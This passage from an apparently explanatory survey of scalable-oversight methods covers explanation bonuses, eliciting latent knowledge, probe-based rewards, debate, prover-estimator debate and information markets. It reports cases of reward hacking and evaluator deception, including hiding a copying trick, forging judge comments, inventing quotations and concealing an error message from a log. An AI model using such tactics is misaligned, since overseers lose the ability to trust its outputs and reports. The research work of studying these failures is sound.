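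Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* proposes a variant that separates the two rewards. The evaluator scores each answer before reading its explanation, but uses everything it has learned from earlier explanations. It gives a bonus only for information it did not already have. With λ = 0.5, the first copied story receives 0.7 + 0.25 = 0.95. After that, if the evaluator can recognise such copies, they receive 0.2 and no bonus, so the policy gets more reward by writing original stories.

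A policy that planned ahead would keep the trick secret and earn 0.7 every time. Saunders avoids this by treating each answer as a separate episode, so the policy gains nothing from protecting later scores.

The explanations also have to generalise. If the policy names one book it copied, the evaluator can catch only copies of that book, but if it says "I take stories from out-of-print magazines", the evaluator can search such magazines next time. Saunders acknowledges that some tricks may have no explanation that generalises. The policy may also learn a trick long before it can explain it, and each kind of explanation earns a high reward only once, which makes explaining hard to learn.

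Both versions need a way to tell true explanations from false ones. As with confessions, this is easier when the policy admits to copying than when it denies copying.

### Why a truthful reporter is hard to train

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is about how to train a model to report what it knows. Its main example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that an AI system operates to protect a diamond. Part of the system, the predictor, predicts what a camera will show if a given plan is carried out. The system chooses a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. A plan that tampers with the camera could produce a perfect-looking video even if a thief takes the diamond.

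To predict the video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. The trainers therefore add a *reporter*, a second output that uses the same computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple plans, where people are sure of the answer, and hope it will also be truthful about plans people can't follow.

Two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's own representation into an answer. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the plan and the video.

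The two give the same answers whenever people are right, so the training examples do not favour either one, as in the impossibility result by Friedl and colleagues. If people mislabel 50 of 10,000 examples, the simulator reproduces those mistakes and fits the data better.

A simulator's report doesn't help the evaluator because it depends only on things the evaluator can already see. Given the video and the plan, the expected true value is the same with or without the report.

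Christiano and colleagues look for a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a training strategy if they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails. The example shows that training could produce a simulator, but not how often it would.

### Using a model's features as the reward

Trainers can also skip the report and read the model's internal features with probes. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Features as Rewards* to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter language model, to correct its own false claims.

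1. The original model wrote long answers to about 21,000 factual questions. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, used web search to check nearly 5 million claims in them, and marked 23% as unsupported.

2. The researchers trained one probe to find claims in the text and another to estimate the probability that each claim is unsupported.

3. During reinforcement learning, whenever that probability was at least 0.7, the policy had to keep, retract or correct the claim.

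4. Two further probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, estimated the probability that the reply had dealt with the error. This estimate was the main part of the reward. A language model also checked that the reply was readable and specific.

During training, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as that copy processed the policy's text, so the policy could affect the reward only through what it wrote. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, the probe read the policy's own activations, which training could change.

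Prasad and colleagues found that the probes' probabilities closely matched the observed frequencies on held-out data. The probe for unsupported claims ranked a random unsupported claim above a random supported one 94% of the time. It did less well on the trained policy's new answers, where 85% of the claims it flagged were unsupported but it found only 56% of all unsupported claims.

The complete system, which wrote 32 replies to each flagged claim and used the probes to choose one, reduced unsupported claims by 58%. The trained policy made 10% fewer such claims even without corrections. Inserting corrections while the model was still writing made the rest of the answer more accurate, which contributed another 35 percentage points, and the corrections themselves contributed the remaining 13. With the same monitoring and its own inserted corrections, the original model reduced unsupported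 claims by about 31%, which means much of the benefit did not require reinforcement learning.

After training, the policy dealt properly with 52% of the unsupported claims that the monitor caught, up from 17% before, according to Gemini, so it had not simply learned to fool the reward probes. But training also introduced an error. When the monitor wrongly flagged a supported claim, the original model kept the claim 37% of the time, while the trained policy never did. The reward rules gave zero to every reply that kept a claim, so the policy could predict that defending a true claim would score too low. The monitor raised about 1.3 of these false alarms per answer, compared with 9.6 correct flags.

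The probes also used information that the model could not express well in words. When Prasad and colleagues chose among 256 replies from the untrained model, choices based on the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than choices based on the model's own ratings from 1 to 10. Calculating the rewards for 300 steps cost about $3,800 with the probes, compared with an estimated $344,000 with Gemini and web search.

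Because the probes learn from labels, they could learn what the grader would believe instead of what is true, as a human simulator does. Prasad and colleagues argue that a small probe has less freedom to fit the labels in unintended ways and relies on features the model already has. Gemini supplied both the training labels and most of the evaluation, so a consistent mistake by Gemini could go unnoticed, although the researchers also checked samples by hand. They acknowledge that longer training might still teach the policy to fool the frozen copy.

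### Letting a second model argue

In a debate, one model answers and another, the critic, tries to convince the evaluator that the answer is wrong. If both models are copies of the same policy, the critic has memorised the same stories and may recognise one that the evaluator has never seen.

The critic can make copying score worse than original writing without catching every copy. In the earlier example, an original story scores 0.6, while a copied story scores 0.7 if nobody recognises it and 0.2 if somebody names its source. If the critic names the source with probability q, the copy's average score is 0.7 − 0.5q, which is below 0.6 once q exceeds 0.2. This assumes that false accusations don't lower the scores of original stories.

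*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on difficult mathematics problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model acts as the judge. The policy was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was a frozen, weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

One copy of the policy (the generator) wrote a solution, and another (the critic) wrote a short critique. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The generator's reward was the fraction of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining fraction. Training in both roles updated the same parameters.

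Training with the judge alone reached a peak accuracy of 72.6% on new problems. Debate reached 74.7% and training with the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two. Accuracy with debate also held steady as training continued, whereas accuracy with the judge alone fell while the reward kept rising. This stability matters more in practice than the two extra points, because trainers without an answer key would not know when to stop.

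Without a critic, the generator learned to insert comments falsely attributed to the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and the correlation between its verdicts and the truth fell steadily. With a critic, the correlation stayed stable for much longer, and the generator did not learn to insert fake comments.

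The comparison has some weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the generator's solutions, so slower training may explain part of the delay in hacking. They also combined four debate runs and compared them with three runs without a critic and one with the answer key.

The critic can also exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Its instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on defeating them, and by late in training it rarely conceded.

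In another test, the judge had to answer without reasoning and in fewer than 50 words. Debate still produced more accurate solutions than training without a critic, but this judge's verdicts were much less robust during debate training than the normal judge's. The critic often invented quotations from the solution, and the judge believed them. Letting the generator reply to the critique raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and one critique, although the reply often relied on capital letters and accusations.

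In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues found that the critic learned to judge solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so itself, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The critic had useful information, but the judge did not readily accept it.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In a debate about a long argument, the first debater can divide a claim into smaller claims and the second can challenge one of them, and they repeat this until a person can check what remains. But the first debater can divide a false claim so that nobody can find the false part.

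Suppose a debater says that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. A quick test shows both debaters that a factor exists, but finding it would take far too much computation. The second debater therefore knows the argument is wrong but cannot say which range contains a factor.

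*Prover–estimator debate* lets the second debater express this uncertainty. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a game between a prover, which gives and defends an answer, and an estimator, which assigns probabilities.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator gives its probability that the correct answer is yes, and the prover earns a small reward if a random draw with that probability matches its own answer.

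2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.

3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.

4. The software draws one combination at random from those probabilities and works out what it implies about the original claim. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.

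5. The prover chooses a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it. The stakes rise each time. At the last level, human judgment replaces the random draw.

For example, suppose the estimator gives a claim a probability of 0.9, and the claim is true only if ten subclaims are all true. If it then treats the subclaims as independent and gives each a probability of 0.9, the probability that all ten are true is only about 0.35. A prover that said "too high" gains an average of about 0.55 times the stakes.

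In the example of the large number, suppose exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor. The estimator can treat exactly one subclaim as false, with each equally likely to be the false one. It then assigns a probability of zero to "the number is prime" and 0.9 to each subclaim. If the prover can't tell which range contains the factor, whichever subclaim it chooses is true 90% of the time. The estimator's probabilities are then unbiased given what the prover can work out, even though the estimator never finds the factor.

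The main theorem has two parts. In both, d is the number of levels below the original question and ρ (rho) measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its subclaims.

- If an honest prover can answer every subclaim and its argument is stable enough, it can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator.
- For any prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to (its probability of answering correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η, where η can be as small as we like if the estimator uses enough computation.

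An argument is *ρ-stable* if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε, however the changes are correlated. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support. Reversing a random quarter of the supportive studies is just enough to remove the majority, so ρ = 4. A proof with 100 essential steps is much less stable. If exactly one random step is wrong, each step is wrong 1% of the time but the proof always fails, so ρ = 100.

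An honest prover may lose if every argument it can find is unstable. The second part of the theorem does not require stability, so the protocol can reject good arguments but does not reward bad ones. The 2025 version defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong. A July 2026 revision fixed this.

The rewards can be too small for practical training. If ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest prover is guaranteed a reward of only 1/256, or about 0.0039. A prover that is right 60% of the time can earn at most 0.0023 + η, so η has to be well below 0.0016 to separate the two provers' rewards. The estimator's computation grows with 1/η² and with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per level. The second factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

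The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but constructing it requires the true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with language models to future work. They suggest updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always faces an estimator adapted to its current strategy.

### Predicting what a judge will finally believe

Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) uses one model to predict what a person will believe about a question at the end of the procedure. A second model searches for an argument that will move the person as far as possible from that prediction. The person reads the argument, the first model predicts again, and the process repeats. The first model does best if it takes the second model's future arguments into account, so the prediction settles when neither model predicts that another argument will move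 it.

The prediction works like a market price. Let F be the person's final belief and Aₜ the arguments given so far. An ideal predictor's price is

Pₜ = E[F | Aₜ],

and, as with Samuelson's wheat price, E[Pₜ₊₁ | Aₜ] = Pₜ, so nobody can use the arguments so far to predict which way it will move. But its error as an estimate of the true value U has two parts:

Pₜ − U = (Pₜ − F) + (F − U).

The first part averages zero given Aₜ. The second is the person's own error, which the market does nothing to remove.

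In the copied-story example, if neither model reveals the source, the person ends up believing the story is worth 0.7, when it is worth only 0.2. The price settles at 0.7, and nobody can predict a change in it. A policy that used its memory of the source can predict the whole error of 0.5.

If the second model's information includes the source, the model has a strong incentive to reveal it, because that would move the person's estimate from 0.7 to 0.2. A convincing false accusation would be rewarded just as much, unless a later argument would expose it. And if the person always believes the latest argument, the market may never settle on a prediction.

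Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a simple version with existing language models. A model gave a probability that a claim was true, a copy of it argued for changing that probability, and the first model answered again. The exchange ended after ten answers, or earlier if the last three were within 0.2 of one another. This rule counts answers of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 as settled, even though the probability may still be rising.

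Across five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics, the average change in accuracy ranged from −1 to +10 percentage points depending on the model family, with the Qwen models gaining most. Gho and colleagues compared each final answer with the model's first answer, so part of the gain may have come from more chances to think. They prompted the models without training them, so the experiment doesn't show whether a policy would learn to exploit the procedure.

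### Buying information about information

A true statement can mislead a buyer if the seller leaves out context. In an example from Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026), the buyer is a forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0.1. A claim raises this to 0.4, but further context would lower it to 0.2. The forecaster's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. It would value the claim at 0.31 after seeing only the claim, but would value the claim and context together at 0.04 after seeing both. A seller who knows both therefore earns more by leaving out the context.

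Their *recursive inspection protocol* lets the buyer check what it may be missing. A language model acting for the buyer inspects the offers and can ask the market for information about them before it decides which to buy. The market responds with new offers, and another model can inspect those in the same way, down to a fixed depth. Any information they buy along the way remains available for all later decisions.

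This information is worth keeping because it may be useful beyond the purchase it was meant to inform. Suppose a buyer learns that raw legumes are toxic and, while checking that claim, learns that boiling removes the toxins. If the buyer then decided on dinner without the second fact, they would avoid legumes altogether.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh proved that a Bayesian buyer who has not yet seen the offers expects to do at least as well with this protocol as with any other that uses only purchased information in the final decision. They have built a working server for such a market. But they consider the protocol unsuitable for training, where a model has to spend resources generating new information instead of selling what it already has.

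For training, they propose a mechanism that generalises market making. Copies of a model add information one after another until none expects to gain by adding more. The evaluator then uses everything it has learned to work out how much each contribution improved its decision, and rewards the contribution by that amount minus the cost of producing it. In the forecasting example, ignoring these costs, the claim earns −0.05 and the context +0.09, so a copy no longer gains by leaving out the context if another copy can supply it.

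Misleading objections can still win when the penalty for answering them is too large. Suppose a first argument correctly recommends option 1, a second argument with a small penalty appears to refute it, and a third would answer the second but carries a penalty of 100. Nobody will make the third argument, because option 1 is worth only 1 more than the alternative. The first copy predicts this and never recommends option 1. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the loss can't exceed some measure of the penalty for defending the right answer, but have not yet done so.

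### Which information each approach reaches

| Approach | Main assumption | Evidence from language models | Information it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | The evaluator can check explanations and learn from them | OpenAI's confessions are the closest test | Anything the policy can describe, including events nobody else saw |
| Features | A probe reads what is true, not what the grader would believe | Training with 58% fewer unsupported claims in Prasad and colleagues' full system | What the frozen model represents, even if it can't say it |
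| Debate | The judge can tell valid criticism from false criticism | Training with higher and more stable accuracy in Kenton and colleagues' experiments | What the critic also knows or can work out |
| Markets | The judge's belief is right after all the arguments | Prompting only, with mixed results in Gho and colleagues' tests | What another participant can supply cheaply enough |

Mistakes about events the evaluator can't see are the hardest to correct. In the earlier software installation example, the agent hid an error message, so the log contained no trace of it. However capable they are, a critic or a frozen model reading the same log has no more information than the evaluator. Kenton and colleagues also kept the generator's private reasoning from the critic. Giving the critic that reasoning, or a full record of the agent's commands, would help much more with this problem than another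 round of debate.

Debate and markets are better suited to facts that the evaluator could have worked out but didn't, such as a mistake in a proof. They work best when a critic can demonstrate the flaw briefly. If the policy made a string with a one-way function and the evaluator needs to know the input, a critic that doesn't have the input can't find it either. A probe on the policy's activations as it makes the string might detect the input, but the policy could then learn to change those activations.

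A quality that the evaluator never measures needs a different remedy, which is for the trainers to change the evaluator's instructions. For example, a critic can point out that a report is unclear, but this has no effect on the score if the judge's instructions cover only accuracy.
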